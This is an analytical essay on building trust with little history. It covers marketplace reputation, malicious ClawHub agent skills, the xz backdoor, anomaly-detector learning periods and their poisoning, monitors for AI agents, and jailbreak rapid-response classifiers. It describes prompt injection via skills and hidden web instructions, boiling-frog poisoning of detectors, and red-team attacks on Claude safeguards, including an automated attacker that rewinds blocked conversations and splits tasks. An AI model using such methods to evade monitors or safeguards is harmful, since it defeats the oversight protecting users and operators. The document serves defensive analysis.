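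If the seller can collect 20 payments before the first complaint appears, the gain from cheating is $3,600 and the necessary dues rise to $4,000, or almost 250 discounted sales. Few honest sellers would stay that long. A marketplace can instead limit newcomers to one open order at a time, or hold payments to them until the goods arrive. Either rule keeps the gain from cheating small enough that modest dues outweigh it.

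Dues deter only those who expect to come back. In the model, nobody knows in advance when they will leave, but a real thief may plan to commit one large theft and never return. At launch, there are also no established members to collect dues. The first members have a reason to behave only if they expect their reputations to be worth something later, which is far from certain on a marketplace that may not survive the year.

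### Other ways to make identities costly

Dues punish people who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick accept this objection and call the distrust of newcomers an inherent social cost of easy identity changes. They examine several alternatives.

A money entry fee deters cheating as well as dues do, and in principle wastes nothing, because the operator can distribute the money to members. But people differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick imagine a community in which rich members value money at a hundredth of what poor members do. If 10% of members leave each period, the fee must be about 111 to deter a rich member from cheating, but a poor member's whole stay is worth at most 10, so the fee would keep poor members out.

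Honest members can get a deposit back, but someone has to hold the money and decide who forfeits it. Relying on such a holder was the weak point of Evolution, a darknet drug market that kept buyers' payments in escrow until delivery. In March 2015 its administrators disappeared with an estimated $12 million.

Vouching lets an established member stake its standing on a newcomer. EigenTrust, which passes trust from peer to peer, uses a mild version of this. Vouching works badly at launch, when few members have standing to stake, and it favours newcomers who already know a member.

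If each person can have only one identifier, dues are unnecessary, because a cheat cannot return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that this does not require members to reveal who they are. In their illustration, a member writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that this person has not had an identifier before and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the intermediary never sees. Cryptographers can do the same with *blind signatures*. Someone must still establish who is a distinct person, and an attacker who can buy or borrow other people's identities can get around the limit.

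### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and accounts. They extend it by downloading *skills* from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with program code. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than one week old.

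The security firm Koi began checking the ClawHub marketplace in late January 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills then listed were malicious and that 335 of them apparently came from a single campaign. A typical malicious skill posed as a cryptocurrency tool or a YouTube summarizer. Its professional-looking instructions included installing a "prerequisite" that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

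By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 12% to under 8%, so a user choosing a skill at random was somewhat safer.

The one-week rule was a form of dues, and it failed because an attacker can wait out the week on many accounts at once. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Nothing distinguished these accounts in advance from those of honest new publishers. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, the only signs of quality that users had. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) adds that attackers republished the same malicious skills under new names or new authors, which is whitewashing.

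Other counts vary widely. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, a threat research group at Palo Alto Networks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* confirmed only 76 cases, but its researchers checked each by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a survey of 98,380 skills from several registries, in which 157 (0.16%) were confirmed as malicious by their behaviour. The strictness of the test and the choice of registries probably explain much of the difference. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns, so a high percentage may mean that a few people uploaded many malicious skills.

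OpenClaw responded by having skills scanned automatically, and described the scans as one layer of defence among several. But *Context Matters* (2026) found that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on the marketplace Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. If about 8% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, as in Koi's February count, at least five in six of the warnings there were false positives, and users would have good reason to ignore them.

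The problem continued after the launch. A campaign on Skills.sh in July 2026 reached 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted in early August, according to Li and colleagues. They classify it among the campaigns that manipulated rankings, so the installation count may overstate the number of victims. The hosts removed the malicious listings within twelve hours of learning about them, but copies survived in other collections and on users' machines, so the quick removal did little for people who already had the file.

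### Waiting periods for new software

Programmers build most software from packages that other people publish, and their tools often install new versions automatically. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes that this lets a malicious release spread quickly. An attacker who steals a trusted publisher's password can reach thousands of projects before anyone looks at the code. In such a case, the publisher has a long record of good releases and only the latest release is new, so some programmers now treat the release as a newcomer and wait several days before installing it.

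The main evidence for waiting comes from William Woodruff, a security engineer who argued for these "cooldowns" in November 2025. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Willison (2025) says the effective window for such attacks is often only a few hours. Ten cases are a small sample, and they include only attacks that somebody eventually caught.

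Five JavaScript package managers introduced or extended waiting periods in about six months from September 2025, and the main Python installers followed. Interest grew further after an attack on LiteLLM, a popular AI software package, which led Willison (2026) to return to the subject on 24 March. Dependabot, a widely used tool that proposes updates, now waits three days by default, and a tool from the security company Snyk waits 21 days. Microsoft's code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, except for publishers on a trusted list. Nesbitt considers two hours far too short.

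insanitybit (2025) objects in *On Dependency Cooldowns* that waiting to install new versions also delays bug fixes and security patches, often when users need them urgently. Dependabot partly addresses this by exempting security updates from the wait, which is important because AI models can quickly turn patches into attacks. Datadog Security Labs points out that waiting does not help against accidental vulnerabilities, which can go unnoticed long after any waiting period ends. Sonatype sells a competing product, but its *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* rightly makes a similar point about malicious code that outlasts the wait.

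If everyone waits before installing a new release, the benefit depends on who discovers the malicious ones. If automatic scanners and researchers inspect releases as they appear, they can catch a bad one before anyone installs it, and users lose little beyond the delay. But if discovery depends on a victim noticing something odd, a seven-day wait moves the attack to day eight and leaves the number of victims about the same. Woodruff's eight short attacks therefore support universal waiting only to the extent that inspectors, rather than victims, discovered them.

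Both routes probably matter, in which case people who don't wait bear risk for those who do. Some accept that risk knowingly. Nesbitt describes how Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, puts new packages into an "unstable" edition first and moves them to a "testing" edition after two to ten days. The unstable edition attracts users who accept breakage in return for new software. On an ordinary package registry, the early installers are those who haven't heard of waiting periods, including beginners and small projects with no security staff. A default wait combined with inspection by paid reviewers would spread the risk more fairly than advice that only well-informed users follow.

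### Trust built patiently and then spent

Dues and waiting periods are designed to stop attackers who want quick results. A patient attacker can behave well until their record is good enough, then exploit it once to cheat. The fake painting on eBay was an early attempt at this. In a related attack on anomaly detectors, an intruder slowly shifts the detector's learned baseline of normal activity.

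The best-known case is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably false identities controlled by the same people, complained that the project's overworked volunteer maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on many servers through SSH.

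Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, 34 days after that release. He had noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. By then the code had reached testing editions of several Linux systems, including Debian's unstable edition, but not the stable editions that most servers run. A seven-day wait would not have stopped it, but Debian's slower path to a stable release kept it from most servers. Freund found it as an early user of the new version, not through an automatic scanner.

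A reputation score would have given no warning. A contributor with 500 good changes has a beta score of 0.998, and one malicious change lowers it only to 0.996. Dues would not have helped either, because they must be as large as the gain from betrayal, and access to a large part of the world's servers is worth far more than two or three years of one programmer's work. When the gain is that large, the only practical defence is to limit what contributors with good records are allowed to do, for example by requiring a second person to review every change, whoever wrote it, and rebuild every release.

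A version of the attack that took less effort appeared in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through a service called Postmark. An outsider had published it under the same name as Postmark's own code. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the attacker controlled, and the security firm Koi found it about a week later. The package had apparently been on the registry for only days before the malicious version, despite its many releases. An attacker can quickly build up a record measured in versions or downloads by publishing often, so such a record is not evidence of a long history.

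Attackers used the same approach on skills in 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the attackers behind the July campaign cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later. In June, researchers at Air Security demonstrated a version that left the skill unchanged. According to Li and colleagues, the skill told agents to consult a web page that the researchers controlled. The page was harmless while reviewers examined the skill and became malicious once the skill had gathered users. The researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents, and no scanner flagged the attack. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on outside instructions that somebody could change in this way.

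In these cases, the reputation was attached to a name, but the harm came from content that had changed since people judged it. A marketplace can reduce this risk by attaching ratings to an exact version and treating each changed version as new. It could also require skills to include everything they use, though this would rule out many legitimate skills that look up current information.

### Reputation registries for AI agents

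AI agents that pay other agents for services need some way to judge agents they haven't dealt with before. The most prominent attempt to provide one in 2026 is ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. A blockchain is a public ledger that no single operator controls, so a marketplace cannot quietly delete an agent's bad reviews or refuse to share them with a competitor.

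ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and points to a description of what it offers. Clients rate agents in the reputation registry. Independent checkers use the validation registry to record whether they could confirm an agent's work, for example by running the task again. The standard does not define an official score, but anyone can compute one from the public ratings using the beta formula, EigenTrust or another method.

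Because identities are easy to create, the weaknesses that Friedman and Resnick analysed in 2001 return. An agent's owner may not rate the agent from the owner's own account, but can open any number of other accounts and rate it from those. The standard states that such Sybil attacks are possible, and its built-in function for summarizing ratings therefore requires the user to specify which clients' ratings to count. This list plays the same role as EigenTrust's list of pre-trusted peers, but each user has to supply their own. A new user who knows none of the raters gets little protection, even from a registry with thousands of ratings.

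Agents also make it less clear what an identity refers to. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without having earned it. Even without a sale, the owner can replace the AI model behind an agent or rewrite its instructions while keeping the identity number and ratings. A human seller with ten years of honest dealing is still the same person, but an agent with the same record may be running on a model released the day before, and its old ratings are weak evidence of how the new model will behave.

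This may not matter much for small payments, since a client can try an unknown agent on a cheap task and compare the results. For larger payments, the validation registry is probably more useful than the ratings, because a checker examines the work rather than the agent's history. An agent's owner could also post a deposit that a client can claim if the work fails the check. That would protect the client starting with the first transaction, provided the deposit covers the loss and the checker is independent of the owner.

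## Anomaly detectors that must first learn what is normal

An anomaly detector compares what a user, computer or program is doing now with what it did before, so it doesn't need other people's reports, as a reputation system does. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning assumed that someone who breaks into a computer system, or abuses legitimate access to it, will use it in unusual ways.

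In Denning's model, the system logs each action, including who took it, when, and what it affected. It summarizes the log in statistical profiles, such as a user's usual number of logins per day, and reports activity that departs too far from this baseline. In one version of the test, an observation is abnormal if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean of earlier observations. The administrator doesn't have to define normal activity in advance, but the detector has to observe it for a while first. Vendors call this time the *learning period*.

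### Learning periods in commercial products

Defender for Identity, a widely used Microsoft security product, monitors the servers that check logins on a company's network. Microsoft publishes a learning period for each of the product's alerts. One of the longest, listed in *Other security alerts*, is for unusual remote connections through a virtual private network (VPN). Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* and Amazon Web Services' *GuardDuty RDS Protection* list learning periods of one to two weeks for cloud services.

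| Product | Activity it looks for | Learning period |
|---|---|---|
| Defender for Identity | Weakened encryption that suggests a forged login ticket | 5 days |
| Defender for Identity | Password guessing | 1 week |
| Defender for Identity | Unusual searches for user accounts | 15 days per computer |
| Defender for Identity | Unusual additions to privileged groups | 4 weeks per login server |
| Defender for Identity | Unusual VPN connections | 30 days and at least 5 connections, per user |
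| Defender for Cloud Apps | Logins from two places too far apart to travel between | 7 days per new user |
| Amazon GuardDuty | Unusual database logins or queries | Up to 2 weeks per new database |

Many of these learning periods restart for each new user, computer or database, and rare use can extend them indefinitely. The VPN alert requires five connections in the last 30 days, so an employee who connects once a month never builds up enough history. Microsoft's atypical travel alert ends its learning period after 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. That covers busy users sooner, but someone who has stolen a new employee's password could end the period in an afternoon by logging in ten times.

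Detectors can produce false positives when they have little baseline data, so vendors mostly suppress alerts at first and accept false negatives instead. For instance, Defender for Cloud Apps raises no alerts for new locations during its first seven days.

Some alerts need no baseline, so the products can still detect some threats during this time. Defender for Identity can immediately report the use of a login ticket for an account that doesn't exist, attempts to exploit several known software flaws, and any activity on a decoy account, which has an attractive name but no legitimate use. According to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs*, GuardDuty comes with lists of internet addresses that attackers are known to use. At first, the products mainly lack the ability to spot an intruder who has a valid password and does nothing that is suspicious in itself.

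Customers can also get more alerts by lowering the threshold for certain Defender for Identity alerts. Microsoft says the product then raises those alerts without waiting for the learning period to end. A test mode lowers the thresholds of all adjustable alerts for up to 60 days. Microsoft advises caution because the product also flags more legitimate activity at lower thresholds.

### Why a short record gives weak detection

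Suppose that a detector counts how many files an employee opens each day. So far the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 20. The detector should raise an alarm when a day's count is too high to be normal, but on no more than one normal day in 1,000. The threshold that achieves this is called a one-sided 99.9% prediction limit. If the daily counts are independent and follow a normal distribution, the limit after n days is

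mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation observed so far and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

If the detector had the true mean and standard deviation, the multiplier would be 3.09 and the limit would be 100 + 3.09 × 20, or about 162. After five days, it has only estimates. The square root, which allows for error in the mean, is 1.095. The multiplier t, which allows for error in the standard deviation, is 7.17 with four degrees of freedom. The limit is therefore 100 + 7.17 × 20 × 1.095, or about 257. After 30 days, t has fallen to 3.40 and the square root to 1.017, which gives a limit of about 169.

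Almost all of the difference comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation. After five days, uncertainty about the mean alone would raise the limit only from 162 to 168. Five observations are enough to estimate someone's average day fairly well, but they give a poor estimate of how much their days vary, and an alarm for rare events depends heavily on that variation.

The next table applies this to an intruder who uses the employee's account to open 100 extra files in one day, bringing the expected count to 200. Its figures are for the case where the estimates are exactly right.

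| Days of record | Alarm limit | Chance of detecting the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 257 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 211 | 29% |
| 14 | 180 | 84% |
| 30 | 169 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 162 | 97% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first two weeks, which fits the periods vendors have chosen. After a month, more data barely helps.

An administrator could ignore the uncertainty and use the multiplier of 3.09 from the start. After five days, the chance of a false alarm on a normal day would average 2.4% instead of 0.1%. In a company with 1,000 monitored accounts, that is about 24 false alarms a day instead of one. If the company has one real intrusion a month, fewer than one alarm in 700 would be real, and reviewers would probably stop reading them carefully. The looser limit would produce only one false alarm a day but miss nearly every intrusion of this size, and no threshold avoids both problems while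 the record is so short.

Real activity is less regular than the formula assumes. A baseline covering Monday to Friday contains no weekend, and one covering two weeks may contain no end-of-month accounting, so the first occurrence of either can look like an attack. File counts also tend to include a few very busy days that would be almost impossible under a normal distribution. Denning pointed out that, by Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean, whatever the distribution. But guaranteeing that 99.9% of values are covered takes about 32 standard deviations, which would put the alarm limit at 732 files even if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

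### When the attack becomes part of the baseline

An attacker who strikes during the learning period may go undetected. The attacker's activity may also enter the baseline, in which case the detector will treat similar attacks as normal after the learning period ends, much as an SSH client trusts an impostor's key that it stored at the first connection. A longer learning period reduces the first danger but may not reduce the second, because it also gives an intruder more time to influence the baseline.

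The pattern of the extra activity matters as much as its amount. Suppose an intruder opens 1,000 extra files during the 30-day learning period in the example. If these are spread evenly, the mean rises to 133 and the alarm limit to 202. If the intruder instead opens 200 extra files on each of five days, the mean is the same, but the standard deviation rises from 20 to about 78 and the limit to about 404. The intruder could later bring a day's count to 300 without setting off an alarm.

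Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic data from Abilene, a high-speed American research network with 12 hubs. The detector they attacked uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of measurements. Abilene's traffic was measured every five minutes on 54 links. Normal traffic stays close to combinations of four such patterns, and the detector raises an alarm when traffic strays too far from them.

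In the simulated attack, someone who controls one hub plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. During the week before, the attacker sends meaningless extra traffic, or chaff, along the same route. PCA derives its baseline from variation in the traffic, so the chaff shifts the baseline towards the attacker's route and makes the flood look less unusual. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Chaff was more effective when the attacker sent more of it while the hub was already busy, which requires observing only local traffic.

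An attacker did better still by increasing the chaff slowly, so that the detector retrained on slightly more contaminated data each time. Rubinstein and colleagues called this "boiling frog" poisoning. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%. The attacker must control a hub on a backbone network, which is difficult, and the results come from a single network. Still, growth of 5% a week could easily pass for an increase in ordinary use. Increasing the number of patterns did not protect the detector.

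### Making the baseline harder to poison

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied three poisoning schemes against the same kind of detector and built a more robust replacement, ANTIDOTE. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, so a few extreme values can dominate. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their median. A few extreme values hardly change it, however extreme they are. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold in a way that suits the data better.

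In the file example with five poisoned days, the median absolute deviation, rescaled to be comparable with a standard deviation, would typically be about 26 instead of 78. A limit calculated from it and the median would be about 195 instead of 404, so the day with 300 files would set off an alarm. Rubinstein and colleagues found that ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector on clean data and much better on poisoned data. The protection depends on most of the record being clean, because an intruder who is active on more than half of the days controls the median as well.

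*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need to make a real attack pass as normal under three common detection methods. A company could compare that number in advance with how many events an outsider could plausibly insert during the learning period. Attackers can also corrupt training data to disrupt legitimate users, as Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) observe in *Integrity Attack Case Study*. A company whose detector keeps blocking its own staff may well switch it off.

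Another approach is to remove attacks from the record before the detector learns from it. Nobody can check millions of network packets by hand, so Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, automated the work. They assumed that a given attack usually appears only for a short time. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training data into slices of about three hours and train a separate small detector, or micro-model, on each slice.
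2. Have every micro-model judge every packet in the training data. An attack looks normal to the few micro-models trained while it was happening and abnormal to the rest.
3. Remove packets that too many micro-models consider abnormal, and train the final detector on what remains.

Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers, about four million packets in all. They used 300 hours to train the micro-models, 100 to build the final baseline and 100 for testing. Anagram, one of the two detectors they tested, caught none of the attack packets when trained on the raw data, because the same attacks were already in its baseline. When trained on cleaned data, it caught all of them on all three servers. Cleaning the data also raised the share of attack packets caught by Payl, which learns differently, from 0% to 77% on one server, from 40% to 61% on another and from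 64% to 87% on the third.

The 100% figure refers to a small group of attacks on web forum software, although the detectors also recognized several internet worms that the researchers injected. Anagram still wrongly flagged 0.34% of packets on one server, about 2,200 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 70 attack packets. Cretu and colleagues therefore proposed sending flagged packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server, which could check them without a human reviewer.

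The cleaning method fails when an attack is present throughout the learning period. When the researchers put one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final baseline, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They suggested that organizations exchange descriptions of abnormal traffic, so that a site where the attack is rare can help clean the data of a site where it is constant. An attacker would then have to poison all the sites at once. But an organization needs partners with similar systems and has to trust what they send.

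### Covering the learning period

A new employee's detector could start with a baseline borrowed from colleagues. Suppose accountants' personal averages vary around 100 files a day with a standard deviation of 40, while each accountant's daily counts vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 20. The combined standard deviation for a newcomer is √(40² + 20²), or about 45, so a company with plenty of data on other accountants can set a 99.9% limit of about 238 on the first day. The newcomer's own record produces a tighter limit after six days. Borrowing therefore helps most at the beginning, and it helps more when the colleagues are more alike.

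Commercial products already use other people's activity to judge what is normal for a user. Defender for Cloud Apps ignores apparent impossible travel between places that other people in the organization regularly use, which prevents many false alarms from business trips and remote connections. The same rule helps an intruder who connects from a city where the company has an office.

Known-attack signatures, which are stored patterns of earlier attacks, work immediately but catch only some attacks. When Cretu and colleagues gave the poisoned Anagram detector a set of signatures, the detector caught 17% to 20% of the attack packets, compared with 100% after cleaning. Decoy accounts complement signatures because they can expose a new kind of attack if the intruder touches one. A company installing a detector could set up a few decoys the same day at little cost.

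Training in a clean environment, such as an isolated copy of the network, keeps intruders out of the baseline. But staff and customers behave differently in a test network, and Cretu and colleagues warned that artificial training data may give an unrealistic picture of the detector's real environment. The detector is then likely to produce a burst of false positives when it goes live. Stored logs are more realistic and can shorten the learning period considerably, though they may contain old attacks and would need cleaning. GuardDuty analyses only activity that begins after the customer turns it on, even if the customer has years of logs.

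Baselines also go out of date. Defender for Cloud Apps compares each session with activity over the past month, so old habits drop out of its baseline as new ones enter. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, studied detectors that recalibrate and update themselves without an expert. Continuous relearning removes a single episode of poisoning once it leaves the window, but it also lets the boiling frog method work. A sensible precaution is to keep an older baseline and occasionally compare the current one with it, because growth of 5% a week is hard to see from one week to the next but reaches 63% after ten weeks.

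The company may do best to accept the false alarms for its most valuable accounts. A reviewer who could not cope with 24 a day from the whole company could handle those from 20 administrators, about one every two days at the 2.4% rate. The company could return to the normal thresholds once the baselines were ready.

### Baselines for AI agents

AI agents call software tools, read files and send messages. A log of these actions can serve as a baseline, just as a log of human activity can. One of the main threats is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. A hijacked agent may then depart from its baseline, for example by sending a customer list to an address it has never used.

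*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a group of cooperating agents as a graph that shows which agents and tools interact. A monitoring model examines individual agents, the messages between them and whole paths through the graph, so it can flag a harmful sequence even if each step looks harmless. Case studies of an email assistant and a general-purpose team of agents show that such monitoring is feasible, but they can't show how many false alarms it would cause across thousands of agents. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network to recognize which plans suit which tasks and how steps normally follow one another. The network can therefore flag both incoherent plans and sensible plans for the wrong task.

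Agents have an advantage over human employees here because a developer can run one through thousands of tasks in an isolated environment before it does any real work. Identical copies can also share a baseline, so 1,000 copies produce 1,000 agent-days of data a day, though the data are less informative if the copies all do similar tasks. An agent's behavior may also vary more than a person's. The same agent can check invoices one hour and rewrite software the next, so a single baseline would have to be very loose. A separate baseline for each type of task would be tighter but based on less data.

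A new model version can suddenly make the baseline useless. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's answers to a set of programming problems that would run as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. This was mainly because the newer version added formatting marks around its code, which was often fine without them. A detector with a baseline from March would have flagged most of the June answers as unusual, even though the model's name had not changed.

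Suppose an agent's old version took about 100 actions a day, with the standard deviation of 20 and the 30-day alarm limit of 169 from the file example. If the new version works more thoroughly and takes 160 a day, it will exceed the limit on about one day in three. A company with 1,000 such agents would get more than 300 false alarms a day. If the new version is more efficient and takes only 60, a hijacker can add about 109 actions on an average day before reaching the limit, up from 69. This case is arguably worse, because there are no false alarms to prompt anyone to update the baseline.

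Restarting the learning period after each update would give attackers a new opportunity, often on a date that the developer has announced publicly. A company can avoid much of this risk by running the new version in isolation on recorded tasks and building its baseline before the switch, while the old version continues to do the real work. Like a marketplace rating, each baseline should apply to an exact version, in this case a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. If the agent uses a hosted model, its owner needs the provider to offer at least fixed versions and advance notice of changes.

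Some checks on agents need no history. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for prompt injection that runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still attempts the same actions, the instructions probably came from the web page or email it was reading, not from the user. The test works on the first day of a new model version, but it roughly doubles the computation. It detects only instructions hidden in material the agent reads, so it would not catch an agent whose owner's account has been stolen, or one that misbehaves on its own.

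## Refusal training and misuse classifiers that learn from attacks

An anomaly detector learns from ordinary activity, which most companies have plenty of. Preventing misuse of an AI model also requires examples of misuse, and before launch a developer has few from real attackers. Refusal training uses such examples to adjust the model itself, while a misuse classifier is a separate and usually smaller system. A classifier is quicker to retrain, and retraining it doesn't change the model's other behaviour, so it is better suited to urgent fixes.

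### The data flywheel

A *data flywheel* is a loop in which use produces data, the data improve the system, and the improved system goes back into use. When the data are jailbreaks, one turn of the loop has five steps:

1. Detect a successful jailbreak, through monitoring, a user's report or a paid tester.
2. Generate variants. A language model rewrites the example for many other harmful requests, so that the classifier learns the method as well as the particular prompt.
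3. Retrain the classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless requests.
4. Check for new false positives by running the classifier on other harmless requests.
5. Redeploy it.

All five steps add to the response latency. A reviewer can later detect attacks that the live classifier missed, because the reviewer can use slower and more expensive methods than a system that must answer within seconds.

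Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave an early demonstration of the loop. They ran six known attack strategies, including disguising a harmful request as another task, encoding it, and leading a conversation towards it gradually, against three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each behind a classifier that screened incoming requests. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy, and another language model produced 1,000 variants per strategy for retraining. They then tested the retrained system on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions that the defender had never seen, such as a request in a different code.

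Retraining the classifier on the variants worked best of the five methods. Averaged over the three models, it cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of the altered versions more than 15-fold. A cheaper method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out attacks, cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse on the altered versions.

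Most of the benefit came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut successful attacks by about another 40%, so the number of variants mattered more than their quality.

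Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, partly because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original level, and partly because they trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection, which the original classifier had probably never encountered. The attacks also came from published methods. People who know how a developer generates its variants may be able to design an attack that those variants don't cover, a possibility the paper left for later research.

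### What a four-day delay costs

Suppose attackers try a new jailbreak 1,000 times a day and succeed half the time. If the developer takes four days to install a fix, the attackers succeed 2,000 times before then. If the fix cuts successes 240-fold, about two a day remain, and these would take more than two and a half years to add up to another 2,000.

In this example, deploying the fix sooner helps far more than perfecting it. Cutting the latency from four days to one would prevent 1,500 successful attempts, while making the fix twice as strong would prevent about one a day. The calculation changes if attackers respond by altering the jailbreak. With a 15-fold cut, about 33 attempts a day still succeed, or 1,000 a month, and the developer has to detect the altered version and repeat the process.

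The example also assumes that somebody notices the jailbreak. If monitoring catches 1% of successful uses, the developer can expect to find the jailbreak after about 100 of them. That takes about five hours if there are 500 a day, but about 50 days if one attacker keeps the jailbreak private and uses it twice a day. Learning from attacks therefore works better against popular jailbreaks than against one that an attacker keeps secret for a valuable use.

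Peng and colleagues describe several conditions that favor the defender. Many people who find jailbreaks are harmless, and they may reveal a method before a dangerous person uses it. Users also tend to try a new trick on something trivial first, such as getting the model to swear. If causing harm requires many exchanges with the model, the developer may intervene partway, as in the simulated collapse of a misuse safety case. But Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm.

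### Synthetic attacks in place of a record

A developer can run much of the loop before launch by inventing the attacks. Anthropic did this with its *constitutional classifiers*, introduced in 2025. The constitution is a written set of rules separating allowed from forbidden content. Language models use the rules to write many examples of both, and the classifier trains on these. The developer can change what the classifier blocks by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for examples from users.

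Hired testers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. A public challenge against a later version in February 2025 produced one. Synthetic data had greatly raised the starting level of protection, but a larger and more varied crowd still found something that the rules and the testers had missed.

Anthropic extended the approach to cyberattacks for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but adds safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic built the cyber classifier by collecting forbidden exchanges, altering them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and repeatedly adding new attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long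 tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those make large-scale misuse possible.

The finished safeguard has two stages. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation. If it does, on most products the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

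In one set of tests, Mythos-level skill was enough to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build such attacks, but only after an average of 27 turns, by which time the model had usually done some of the work. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation after each block and split a task into smaller pieces. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8, and 5% with Fable 5.

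### Bounties and hired attackers

Synthetic attacks reflect what the developer can imagine. To collect a wider range of attacks, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the safeguards before launch, some through a *bounty*, which pays for each jailbreak. Many of these testers worked on Opus 4.8 running safeguards similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
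| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | None |

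None of them found a universal jailbreak. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. The record of old attacks had evidently protected the new model well against them.

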